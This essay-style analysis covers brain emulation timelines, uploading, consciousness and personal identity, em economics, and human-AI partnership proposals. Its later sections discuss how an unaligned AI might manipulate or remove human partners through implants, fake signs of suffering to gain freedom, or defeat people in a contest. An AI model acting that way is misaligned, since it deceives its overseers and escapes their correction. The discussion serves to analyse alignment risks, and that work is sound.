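Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would put it between the late 2060s and the end of the century. The Allen Institute's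 *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also says that simulating a human brain is probably a few decades away.

The late 2040s may be too early even as an optimistic date. In the same article, Schons extrapolates from current prices that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion, so his lower figure for the whole project seems to depend on further savings. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would behave like a human brain in general, not like a particular person. Copying one person's memories and personality would be a further and more speculative step.

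Complete replacement would take longer still to become available to many people. Schons's extrapolation puts each additional human connectome at tens of billions of dollars. The essay on the AI transition estimates that running an emulation would then take about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at a cost of around $40,000 an hour. It uses a forecast that the world will have computing power equivalent to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, which could run about 5,000 people if it were used for nothing else. Both costs would presumably fall, but they would have to fall enormously before complete replacement could help most of humanity.

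The essay's author expects artificial general intelligence within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and says everyone who has thought about the question seems to expect AI to come before brain emulation. This is one person's forecast, but even if AI took the full 20 years, it would arrive in 2046, slightly before Schons's optimistic date for a generic human emulation. AI systems are also improving from month to month, while the best worm models still can't learn.

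More money could narrow the gap. Brain emulation receives perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions. Emulation would progress faster if governments spent as much on it as companies spend on AI, but no government seems likely to do this while the benefits are so distant.

People might also have some time left after AI overtakes them. If they lost political power gradually, a replacement that arrived in 2060 could still help those who had kept enough wealth to buy one. But it would come too late to save anyone's wages if wages collapse as early as they might under Korinek and Suh's model, and people who had lost their income could not afford an operation that costs billions.

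### Could AI finish the work?

If AI arrives first, it could take over the research. The essay on the AI transition estimates that if artificial general intelligence arrived tomorrow, the first human emulation would still take at least about a year. Six months might be possible if everything worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion. AI could design experiments and trace neurons very quickly, but lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, and preparing a brain for imaging takes several weeks. Researchers would also want to test the whole process on mice first, because a mistake with a human brain would kill someone without producing a working emulation.

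Schons is more sceptical about how much AI can help, because emulation requires dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling delicate tissue at speeds limited by chemistry. The two views are more compatible than they seem, because the essay gives a minimum time and assumes superhuman AI and almost unlimited money. The essay also leaves open how many experiments it would take to find the learning rules. A million measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

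If AI does finish the work quickly, people will get their new brains from machines that have already surpassed them, and will depend on the goodwill of those machines or of whoever controls them. If the AI is aligned with people in general, they could safely decline a new brain. If it obeys a company or a government, that company or government would decide who could be copied and at what price, and might prefer not to create rivals. If it is indifferent to people, it would have little reason to spend billions of dollars on each of them.

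People would also struggle to check the result. An AI that understood someone well enough could produce a copy that talked like them and remembered their wedding, but had slightly different loyalties. *The digital sphinx* suggests that people could not tell from the copy's behaviour alone whether it worked like the original. They would need to compare its inner workings with the scan, and by then they might need AI to understand either one.

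The timing premise is more likely to hold if AI speeds up neuroscience without first overtaking people. Google's tracing tool shows that narrow programs can already remove some of the obstacles. But current estimates still put emulation decades away, so governments would probably have to hold back more general AI until then, or let it advance just far enough to do the research and then halt it. The essay gives a rough guess of about 1% for the chance that the world will both agree to such a halt and find emulations useful for safety. Little evidence supports that number, but a halt would be politically difficult. During the halt, people with living brains would not face any better machines, so they would need to replace their brains only if they expected it to end.

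## Would complete replacement save the person, and would it be enough?

The survival premise is that a patient whose whole brain was replaced would survive the operation and could then keep up with AI designed from scratch. Both must be true for the operation to help the patient, even if surgeons could perform it before the contest with AI was over.

### Would the new brain be conscious?

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, for instance if it feels pain rather than just reacting to damage. An electronic copy of you that felt nothing might compete very well, but you would get nothing out of it. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so electronics with the right organisation would be conscious. Biological theorists think only living things can be conscious. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits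 that nobody knows how silicon could produce consciousness, but points out that nobody knows how neurons do it either, and he sees no difference in principle between the two.

His main argument uses gradual replacement. He assumes that each electronic part responds to every input exactly as the old neuron would have done. The person therefore behaves as they would have without the operation, and goes on saying that they are conscious. Three things could happen to their experience:

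- It could vanish suddenly. Replacing one particular part would then turn full experience off. But the surgeon could divide that part into ten smaller ones and replace those in turn. Either experience fades over the ten steps or one of them turns it off, and the surgeon could divide that one too. In the end, either experience fades or all of it hangs on something as small as a single neuron, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely.
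- It could fade. Halfway through, the person might see only in black and white. They would still call a sunset red, and would probably still believe they saw red, because the electronics produce the same responses as the neurons did. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious person who functions normally could be so wrong about their own experience.
- It could remain. This is what Chalmers thinks would happen, and if every partly electronic brain is fully conscious, he infers that a fully electronic one is too.

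In his reply to critics, Chalmers accepted that the first two possibilities are strange without being logically impossible.

Chalmers's argument is about which materials can support consciousness, and people who disagree about what consciousness is can still accept it. Chalmers himself thinks consciousness involves something beyond ordinary physical properties, although *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) describes his argument as a common challenge to theories on which the mind is not physical.

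*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) applies the argument to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. His integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, and implies that an ordinary digital computer has almost none, whatever program it runs. In the thought experiment, surgeons replace Tononi's neurons with electronic ones and tell him only afterwards. He must then give up his theory or accept that he isn't conscious, which most people would find impossible. This is awkward for the theory but doesn't refute it, because nothing he says can show whether he is conscious. By assumption, the electronic Tononi reacts exactly as the living one would if falsely told the same story.

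### What biological theorists deny

Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He collects several objections to different steps of the gradual replacement argument.

The philosopher Ned Block denies that fading is implausible. If consciousness needs living tissue, then it would change as the tissue disappears, and calling this absurd assumes what the argument is meant to prove. Seth adds that people's experience can change without their noticing. Psychologists have found that people can miss large changes in front of their eyes. However, people in those experiments usually see the change once someone points it out, whereas Chalmers's patient would go on denying it forever. Block's objection means the argument doesn't prove that the new brain would be conscious, but it gives no reason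 to think the brain wouldn't be.

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao deny an earlier step in the argument, that an electronic part could do everything a neuron does. Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a chemical messenger that passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. Neurons also sometimes fire to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism, and electronic parts have no metabolism. If the replaced brain works differently inside and the person behaves differently as a result, we have no reason to assume that their experience stays the same. Seth thinks these points challenge the argument without disproving its conclusion.

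Chalmers replied to similar worries from other critics that the copy doesn't have to be exact, as long as it matches the original to within the brain's ordinary fluctuations. This seems right, since people remain conscious after a bad night's sleep or a few drinks, when their neurons behave differently from usual. But whether electronics could get that close is a question for neuroscience, and every extra process that a copy has to track increases the computation it needs.

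Derek Shiller questions whether organisation is enough for consciousness. If we may divide a system into parts however we like, the water in a bucket might briefly have the organisation of a brain. To avoid calling the bucket conscious, he restricts what can count as a part, for example to things that play their role through their own causal powers. He suspects that such conditions may be hard for non-biological systems to meet. They are more of a problem for software on ordinary computers than for a brain with a separate chip in place of each neuron.

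Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, starts from the binding problem, which is how billions of separate neurons produce one experience in which a ball's colour, shape and movement belong together. He conjectures that neurons do this by entering a shared quantum state, which no ordinary digital computer could reproduce. The physicist Max Tegmark has calculated that such states would last only about 10<sup>−15</sup> seconds in a warm brain, far too short to be useful. Pearce accepts the figure for the sake of argument and proposes that experience is a very rapid succession of these states. He says the idea will remain conjecture, and "little more than philosophical hand-waving", until physicists have instruments sensitive enough to test it.

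Pearce rejects the argument for two reasons. He suspects that digital parts couldn't reproduce everything a conscious mind does, so exact replacement would be impossible. He also thinks that matching someone's behaviour wouldn't reproduce their experience, just as you can't learn from a record of one of Kasparov's chess games how the pieces felt to the touch. But he allows that non-biological quantum computers might be conscious in the distant future.

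The two kinds of objection have different practical consequences. If electronic parts can't do a neuron's work, early patients should start to behave oddly, and doctors could stop the replacements. If the parts can do the work but don't support experience, nobody will notice anything wrong. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) recounts Moravec's reply that a simulated person would claim to be conscious, and that we'd have no reason to think they were lying. But they could be sincere and still be wrong, since the same processing would produce the same words whether or not they were conscious. Chalmers predicts that most people will stop worrying once their friends and relatives have partly electronic brains and seem normal. He is probably right, but normal behaviour wouldn't be evidence against a loss that has no effect on behaviour.

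There may also be a middle position. Kleiner suggests in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems, so some unusual electronics might have them too. One candidate is what Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation, where the program can't be separated from the hardware that runs it. If brains work like this and consciousness depends on it, engineers might still build a conscious replacement, but nobody could copy it, back it up or move it to a faster machine. The person would keep their experience but lose most of the software advantages that made replacement attractive.

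### Would it be the same person?

Even a conscious copy might be a different person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and so has the same conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead, so preserving a brain's organisation is not enough to preserve the person.

He develops the worry with a man called Dave, whose brain technicians scan without damaging it. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in a computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But DigiDave would be exactly the same if the scan had destroyed the brain. If he isn't Dave when the brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying it could make him Dave. On this reasoning, a destructive scan would kill Dave and leave a copy.

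One reply is that Dave survives as whoever continues him most closely, which is BioDave if he exists and DigiDave otherwise. The drawback is that Dave's survival in the computer then depends on what happens elsewhere. If a technician forgot to destroy the old brain, DigiDave would not be Dave, even though nothing about him had changed.

Gradual replacement supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with electronics that work in the same way. After one month he is surely still Dave, and the same seems true after two. If no single step ends his life, he is still Dave after 100 months, when no living brain tissue remains. Someone could object that one of the steps kills him, but surgeons could make each step as small as one neuron, and people lose neurons all the time. Someone could also say that Dave dies little by little, but then the normal turnover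 of matter in our brains might be killing all of us.

Chalmers then speeds up the process. If Dave survives replacement over years, he should survive it over hours, then minutes, then seconds. Instant replacement, the limit of this series, is the same as a destructive scan. The argument is weakest at the final step. If a shipyard replaces a ship's planks one at a time, most people would say the same ship remains, but if it builds a duplicate from new planks, they'd say it has built another ship. Identity may depend on the stages in between. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement. He leans towards thinking they would also survive a destructive scan, but says he would hesitate to have one.

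Philosophers disagree about a closely related case, a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% the view that the traveller dies.

The philosopher Susan Schneider, among the best-known sceptics about merging with machines, objected with Joseph Corabi that a destructive scan could take a person from Australia to the United States without passing through anywhere in between, which ordinary objects never do. Chalmers answered that a university can move to another town by decree, and a database can move between computers. His examples show that some things can make such jumps, but they don't show that a person can.

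Corabi and Schneider also argued that if gradual replacement kept someone's stream of consciousness going, technicians could continue the same stream in two places at once, and one person can't be two people. Chalmers replied that the new parts have to work together with the rest of the original brain throughout. A spare copy that doesn't affect the brain isn't part of the stream, and two copies that both affect it would be one system. Splitting that system later would raise a puzzle, but the same puzzle arises without computers.

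The philosopher Derek Parfit studied such splits. Suppose surgeons put each half of your brain into a new body, and both halves kept working and retained many of your characteristics. You can't be identical to both people, because they aren't identical to each other. Yet it would be odd to call this death, since either half's success would have counted as your survival if the other had failed. Parfit concluded that what matters is a relation between a person now and a person later, rather than identity, and you could have that relation to both people. In the same way, Dave might survive as both BioDave and DigiDave, though they would still have to settle who owned his property.

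Parfit's view makes a destructive scan much less frightening, but Chalmers suspects that if there is no deep fact about survival, we have little reason for special concern about *any* future self, including the one who wakes up in your bed tomorrow. Yet he finds this concern impossible to give up. He suggests that if people came to feel it for their uploaded selves, uploading would be no worse than ordinary survival.

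Someone deciding whether to upload would have to combine these doubts. A person who was 80% confident that an upload would be conscious, and 70% confident that a conscious upload would be them, would have to put their chance of surviving at 56%. Those odds are very poor for a healthy person but quite good for someone who is about to die. Gradual replacement would improve the odds, if it ever became possible.

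Improving the new brain would add another risk. Dave's replacement parts work exactly as the old ones did, so his memories and character stay the same throughout. Making him more capable would require changing how the parts work. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete change of mental architecture if it happened gradually, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage. But if each upgrade preserved 99% of what made someone who they were, only about 37% would remain after 100 upgrades. This may not amount to death, since people also change a lot between the ages of five and fifty. Still, the more a person has to change to compete, the weaker the case that they have survived.

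### Uploads against designed AI

An upload probably could not compete without such changes. The person would gain speed and the ability to make copies, but AI systems already have both. An upload would differ from them in its design, which evolution shaped for finding food and dealing with other people. Engineers can build an AI system for accounting or drug discovery and leave out whatever the job doesn't need. An upload would also have to run the machinery for balance and hunger, at least until someone works out which parts it can do without.

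An emulation could cost $960,000 a day, based on the estimate of $40,000 an hour in the essay on the AI transition. That is 400 times the daily cost of the AI agents that a typical OpenAI researcher used in October 2026. If Carlsmith is right about how little computing power it takes to do what a brain does, nearly all of that money would go toward copying how the brain does it. Computing will get cheaper, but this will also lower the cost of running designed AI.

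Uploads would have some advantages over designed AI. An emulation of an experienced surgeon or diplomat would have that person's judgment from the first day, and employers would know what sort of character they were getting. Uploads might be very valuable, but only if emulation arrived while designed AI was still unreliable or its goals were uncertain.

Engineers could also improve an emulation step by step, replacing its memory and then its planning with better versions. Eventually it might match designed AI, but only because it had itself become designed AI that started as a copy of a human brain.

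### What copying does to wages

The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), worked out in detail what might happen if companies could run uploaded people (emulations, or "ems") before anyone could design AI to do most human jobs. His main economic conclusion is that copying would drive wages down to about the cost of running a copy.

Suppose an uploaded accountant earns $50 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run. She, or whoever owns the right to copy her, will keep adding copies until an hour of accounting earns only $2, as would happen with instances of an AI system. Other accountants can't prevent this by refusing to copy themselves, because even if 999 out of 1,000 refuse, the last one can still supply the whole market.

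Biological accountants lose their jobs long before the wage reaches $2 because they can't live on so little, which supports the claim that people must give up their brains to compete. But most uploaded accountants lose their jobs too. If one of them is 10% better than the rest and costs the same to run, employers will want only copies of her. Hanson therefore expected most ems to be copies of a few exceptionally productive people. Someone of average ability who uploaded to avoid losing their income to machines would instead have to compete with a million copies of the best person in their profession.

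If designed AI does the same accounting for $0.20 an hour, even the best accountant's copies can't earn enough to pay for their hardware. Uploading lowers what a person needs to live on, but it doesn't stop wages from falling further. The world Hanson describes therefore depends on emulation arriving before AI, and the evidence suggests AI will arrive first.

### What competition might remove

Uploads that competed successfully might not keep what people value about being human. Bostrom's *The future of human evolution* (2004) describes how unrestricted evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent beings while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about.

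In the scenario he called the "Mindless Outsourcers", uploaded people hire outside programs to do parts of their thinking. Someone who needs to do their accounts buys time on an arithmetic program. Later they hire one program to put their thoughts into words and another to make their personal decisions. Each purchase makes them more efficient, so they cut out the part of their own mind that used to do the job, until no conscious part remains.

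Even a functionalist should take this seriously. In Chalmers's thought experiment, each new part does exactly what the old one did, and his argument that experience would remain depends on that exact match. The outsourcers replace parts of their minds with programs that do the same job in a different way. An arithmetic program doesn't reproduce what happens in a brain when someone adds up a bill, so Chalmers's argument gives no reason to think the program would preserve the experience.

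In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers may remain conscious but lose everything except work. Humor, friendship, sport and music helped our ancestors survive and have children, but they might not help a copy pay for the hardware it runs on. The most successful copies might be those that wanted only what Bostrom called "high-intensity drudgery".

Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, compares this to a 1967 experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. The strands no longer had to infect cells or build protein coats, so those that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 units had shrunk to 220. Sotala argues that human nature also depends on limits that technology will remove, such as our separate minds and our inability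 to rewrite our desires or copy the best workers. People who refuse to change may be outcompeted by those who accept it.

Selection among copies could also be very quick. If companies decided once a month which workers to copy, a thousand rounds of selection would take about 83 years, compared with about 25,000 years for a thousand human generations.

The comparison with RNA exaggerates the danger, though. Spiegelman's strands only had to copy themselves, while a worker has to do something difficult that a customer wants. A commenter on Sotala's essay raised the same objection to a similar computer experiment. In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith made a similar point about "locusts", his name for agents that want only to grow and use up resources as fast as possible. Even they would need great intelligence to solve new problems and build spaceships. Carlsmith regards it as an open question whether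 any intelligent agent that understands itself is conscious. If so, competition can't remove consciousness without also removing abilities that help agents win. He is more doubtful that pleasure would survive, and points out that being kind to the weak brings little advantage.

Hanson took a more favourable view of life as an em. Most people in history have lived close to subsistence, and he didn't think this made their lives worthless. A poor em would never be hungry or ill, and could spend its free time in pleasant virtual surroundings at very little cost. Employers would also prefer to copy people who enjoyed their work. This is a good reply to the worry that billions of copies would be miserable. It is less convincing if selection continues until the workers are no longer much like people, because Hanson's reasons for optimism depend on human nature. It is also uncomfortable to judge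 a society by how satisfied its members are when it has selected them for being satisfied with it.

Coordination might prevent some of these losses. Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. In the first, competition makes everyone worse off by their own standards. If every upload would rather have evenings off but works through them to keep up, all would gain from an enforceable limit on hours. He is fairly optimistic about such cases, because nobody wants the bad outcome. In the second, some competitors have an advantage because of what they want. Someone who wants only to work and multiply has no reason to sign an agreement on leisure, so the others would have to prevent such minds from existing or from growing powerful.

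Bostrom saw no strong reason to accept or reject the assumption that evolution tends towards these outcomes, but he thought that if it does, the only lasting remedy would be a "singleton", a world order (not necessarily a world government) with a single decision-making power at the highest level. Sotala expects every such effort to fail. In his reply to critics, Chalmers raised a practical difficulty with a similar proposal, an "AI Nanny" that would stop anyone from building more advanced AI. A nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI system of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready, someone would probably have built a more intelligent system that it couldn't control.

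A power strong enough to decide which minds may exist could also become a tyranny, or make bad decisions that nobody could correct. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition. His warning about "locusts", minds that want nothing except more copies of themselves, applies to uploaded people as much as to AI systems.

### If replacement is necessary but not enough

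If replacing the brain is necessary to compete with AI but not sufficient, uploaded people will still need protection from stronger rivals. They might rely on property, rights that the machines respect, or help from aligned AI. In most cases, the same protection would work for people with living brains. A law that stops machines from taking an upload's savings can cover a biological person's savings just as easily. Replacing the brain is therefore unnecessary for people who have this protection, and it probably won't save those who don't.

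Hanson has suggested handling relations with advanced machines through ordinary law, much as older generations rely on contracts with younger ones. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer such machines, or that the machines would have much reason to respect human law. Uploading would do little to give people more to offer if designed AI can do everything an upload can, and more cheaply. It might improve their legal position, because machines that wanted legal protection for digital minds might extend it to uploads more readily than to humans.

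Uploads would be safer in some other ways. They wouldn't need farmland, and no pathogen made in a laboratory could infect them. If machines bought up so much land that people couldn't afford food, an upload with a small investment income might survive where a biological person would starve. But an upload would depend completely on whoever controlled its hardware. Unlike a living brain, it could be copied, so a thief who stole the file could run a thousand copies of the person as unpaid workers, edit them until they stopped objecting, and restore them from a backup if anything went wrong.

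Replacement might still appeal to people who don't expect to outcompete machines. Moravec wanted to be able to follow what the machines were discovering, and an enhanced upload might manage this without earning a wage. This is a reason to let people replace their brains, but it doesn't mean they must. They also wouldn't need to hurry, so they could wait until surgeons had tested a gradual method on volunteers for many years.

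## What could give partly augmented humans a lasting role?

The best case for partial symbiosis needs a reason why machines, or whoever owns them, would keep leaving people something to do or decide even if people can't keep up with the machines.

### Licklider's partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) took the idea of symbiosis from biology. His example was a fig tree that only one species of insect can pollinate. The insect's larvae live and feed in the tree's ovaries, so neither species can survive without the other. He hoped that brains and computers would soon work together as closely.

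Licklider didn't count every mixture of people and machines as symbiosis. An ordinary tool just extends the person who uses it. In some automated systems of his day, which he called semi-automatic, operators mainly did whatever engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". Someone who only steps in when an AI agent gets stuck is in much the same position.

In a true partnership, people would set the goals, think of hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also deal with very unlikely situations the computer wasn't programmed to handle. The computer would test the hypotheses, run simulations, find information and draw graphs. It would do some diagnosis and pattern-matching too, but people would be better at both.

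Licklider kept track of his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once he spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into a comparable form, then needed a few seconds to see what they meant. By Amdahl's law, a computer that did that 85% instantly would have made him about 6.7 times as fast. He tracked only himself, and he hoped he wasn't typical. He also noticed that he often chose problems because the clerical work was manageable, so a computer might also have changed which problems he attempted.

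Licklider didn't expect the partnership between humans and computers to last forever. To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone." An Air Force study group had estimated that machines wouldn't do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. Counting from 1965, the partnership has already lasted about four times as long as the 15 years he estimated.

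Two of the jobs Licklider gave humans, thinking of hypotheses and judging results, take skill, and machines now do a fair amount of both. Setting goals is different because it mostly takes the right to decide, which someone can have without being the best at anything. But Licklider said only that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he didn't explain what would stop machines from taking over that job too.

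### Letting AI compete on people's behalf

One answer is to leave people as they are and have aligned AI compete for them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano analysed this possibility using what he called the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy as if they were the second player. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

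Christiano's assumption is that whatever plan an unaligned AI system has for gaining influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources and equally capable aligned AI could follow a plan that gains about as much. For example, if the unaligned system builds chip factories, the aligned AI can build them too. What people gain has to be flexible, like money or computers, so that they can decide later how to use it.

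Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people split into 99 equal groups, and each group uses its own AI to be as effective as the unaligned AI, they should keep about 99% of the influence. Their slow brains would hardly matter, and nobody would need an implant, because their AI would handle everything urgent while they took as long as a century to decide what they wanted. However, the argument is only about keeping what people already have, so someone who starts with no resources and no AI working for them doesn't gain any.

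Christiano also considered how the assumption could fail. Most importantly, alignment may be too difficult. If developers can build powerful AI but can't get it to pursue what people want, the unaligned system has capable help that people lack.

Some of the other problems he listed would remain even if alignment worked. People have bodies, so an unaligned system could release a pathogen that kills them and leaves its computers running, and people can't threaten it in the same way. People can also be persuaded. If an AI system is supposed to do whatever its owner wants, a rival can change what the owner wants instead of defeating the system.

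A reckless opponent also has an advantage over one that wants to survive. Suppose people and an unaligned AI system are equally strong. Whoever attacks has a 60% chance of winning everything and a 40% chance of destroying both sides. If nobody attacks, each side has an even chance of taking charge. The system's only goal is to win. People value winning at 100 points, living under the system at 70 and destruction at zero.

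If people hold back, the system will attack, since a 60% chance of winning is better than 50%. People can then expect 42 points (60% of 70), compared with 60 if they attack first and 70 if they surrender immediately. They would therefore surrender without a fight, even though they are as strong as the system and have the first move. The numbers are invented, and people who thought life under the system would be worthless would attack instead. In either case, having aligned AI of equal ability doesn't secure people an equal share.

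People could also slowly fall behind by insisting on understanding what their AI does. Christiano describes an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument nobody can follow. Its owners can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse and give up every option they don't understand. Suppose such refusals, and the time spent on approvals, reduced people's resources by 5% a year relative to the unaligned AI's. Their share would fall from 99% to 88% after 50 years and to 37% after 100.

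They could avoid this loss if they let their AI choose the methods and decided only what to do with the results. This seems the most sensible form of delegation, but they would have to trust the AI with nearly everything. Delegation requires less of the human brain than any other proposal, but it relies more on the people who have to align the AI.

### Keeping people inside the loop

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2023 that people might not like delegation even if it worked. He discussed the *Culture* novels of Iain M. Banks, in which benevolent superintelligent machines run a rich and comfortable civilisation. Even the humans who go on important missions usually act for the machines. Buterin thought people in such a world would be little more than pets.

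Buterin also doubted that people could keep giving orders to machines far more intelligent than themselves. He was fairly sure that if you were legally the slave of an eight-year-old and could talk to the child for as long as you liked, you could get the child to sign a paper setting you free. He also expected that societies that let machines make decisions would outperform those that insisted on human control.

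Buterin therefore wanted people to take part in the machines' thinking. This could begin with ordinary software, such as an image editor in which an artist and an AI system take turns improving a picture. Brain-computer interfaces would come next, cutting the time a person and a machine need to exchange messages from seconds to milliseconds. He thought this approach might also be safer. If people gave feedback at every step, developers would have less reason to hand high-level planning to the AI, and the AI would be less likely to act against human values.

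A faster interface between a person and an AI system would save little time if the person spends most of that time thinking. Suppose someone makes 1,000 decisions for the system, and each takes ten seconds of thought and two seconds of clicking. Making the clicking instant would reduce the total from 200 minutes to about 167. To save much more, the person would have to think less about each decision, which would give them less control.

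Buterin's objections to human command also apply to his own proposal. An implant would let a person communicate with a machine more quickly, but it wouldn't make that person any harder for the machine to persuade. And if societies that let machines decide outperform those that don't, a society that waits for human feedback at every step will fall behind too. Buterin seems to accept that interfaces wouldn't be enough, since he treats partial symbiosis as a stage on the way to biological improvements to the brain and perhaps uploading.

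Pugnet's manifesto *Phase Lock* (2026) makes stronger claims for interfaces. Pugnet contrasts "alignment-by-control", which restrains a machine from outside, with "alignment-by-integration", which connects human values and intentions directly to the machine. He expects control to work for a few more years but thinks only integration will last. He also thinks people have only a short time to settle the terms before AI becomes too powerful to steer.

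He says interfaces would help in three ways: the brain would serve as a blueprint for aligned AI, brain signals would teach AI what people want, and people could exchange information with machines faster. The brain is a doubtful blueprint, because people often mistreat others once they have power over them. Faster exchange is constrained by the limits of human thought that Zheng and Meister described.

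Using brain signals in training is more promising. Developers now train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a person may give a high rating to an answer that made them slightly uneasy. A sensor might detect that unease. Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here’s how* presents a similar idea from Thorsten Zander, who works on devices that read a person's mental state from outside the skull without effort from the person. Zander thinks this may be the most concrete way to solve the alignment problem, though he co-founded a company that works on it.

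But a brain signal shows how someone reacts to a proposal, not whether the proposal is good. If developers train an AI system to recommend pension plans that make customers feel relieved, it may learn to make bad plans sound reassuring. Training it on spoken ratings would create the same problem, but people may find it harder to guard their feelings than their words. And if nobody understands a plan well enough to judge it, a brain sensor will have no good judgment to detect.

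### Does coupling replace alignment?

niplav argues that most proposals for merging are really proposals for faster interaction. A person at a keyboard can already correct an AI system, inspect it and rate its plans, and an implant would only let them do this more quickly. If none of these methods makes the system safe, using them faster won't help much.

An unaligned system would also have a reason to get rid of a human partner who can change its goals or block its actions. It might remove the person from the loop, or keep them there and control their decisions. If the implant can write to the brain, it might give the system a more direct way to control them. niplav points out that people have long experience of resisting manipulation by speech, but none of resisting direct manipulation of their neurons.

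Implants that only read would avoid this danger, but the system could still mislead anyone who looked at its workings. For example, it might make its internal activity suggest that it was suffering, so that a sympathetic user would give it more freedom.

The writer Tim Urban, whom niplav quotes, described Musk's hope that an AI layer would feel like part of the person. When your limbic system, which is involved in emotion and appetite, makes you hungry, you say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry". You might likewise experience the AI's ideas as your own. niplav replies that the limbic system isn't an agent with different goals and greater intelligence than the rest of the brain. A feeling of unity would also be poor evidence of shared goals, because a system that could influence your feelings could make its plan feel like yours.

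Coupling might still make alignment easier. niplav considers having people with implants do the long-term planning and AI do only short-term work. An AI that never made long-term plans would have fewer chances to pursue goals of its own. But the person would then be the slowest part of the system, and a competitor could move faster by adding an AI planner. People with interfaces might also follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and notice when something was wrong. After collecting such arguments, niplav rated research on interfaces perhaps one and a half times as valuable as before, but still preferred other approaches. That seems about right, because interfaces may help people align AI, but neither Buterin nor Pugnet gives a good reason to think interfaces would make alignment unnecessary.

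### Becoming part of one organism

People would be harder to displace if machines couldn't function without them. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg (2025) suggested that people and AI might eventually become so dependent on each other that they form a single "evolutionary individual", according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*.

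Biologists use this term for a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. Your liver cells, for instance, don't compete to have their own descendants, because they can leave copies of their genes only by helping you have children. Several major steps in evolution combined independent units into larger ones. Genes joined into chromosomes, cells formed animals and plants, and solitary insects formed colonies.

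Using AI every day does not by itself make someone part of such an individual. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* explains that combinations of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, so that selection could favour some combinations over others. This might happen, for example, if parents passed on the AI systems that helped raise their children, and the children later used descendants of those systems to raise their own. If some combinations of family and AI led to more surviving grandchildren than others, selection would act on both together.

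Rainey and Hochberg point to early signs of this, such as AI's influence on how people choose their partners, according to heise online's *Research*. A dating app can affect who has children together, but their children don't inherit the app, and its developers may replace it for reasons unrelated to the family. Schönfeldt notes in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that it is still unclear how people and AI systems that copy themselves could come under this kind of joint selection.

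Selection on families would also take centuries, while AI developers replace their models within months. Companies may be better candidates than families, since they combine people with AI, compete with one another and can change within a few years. But selection among companies would not necessarily favor those that keep people.

### What happened to mitochondria

Rainey and Hochberg's main comparison is with the origin of complex cells, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual*. More than a billion years ago, one microbe took in another and the two began to live as a single cell. The inner microbe evolved into mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal cells.

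By some measures, this was a huge success for the microbe inside. Its descendants, mitochondria, live in nearly all animals and plants, and most animal and plant cells would die without them. But a human mitochondrion has only 37 genes, while its free-living relatives have thousands. Those 37 genes contain the instructions for 13 of the more than a thousand proteins it uses, and the cell's nucleus holds the instructions for the rest. A mitochondrion can't live on its own, and the cell controls how many mitochondria it has and breaks down those that stop working properly.

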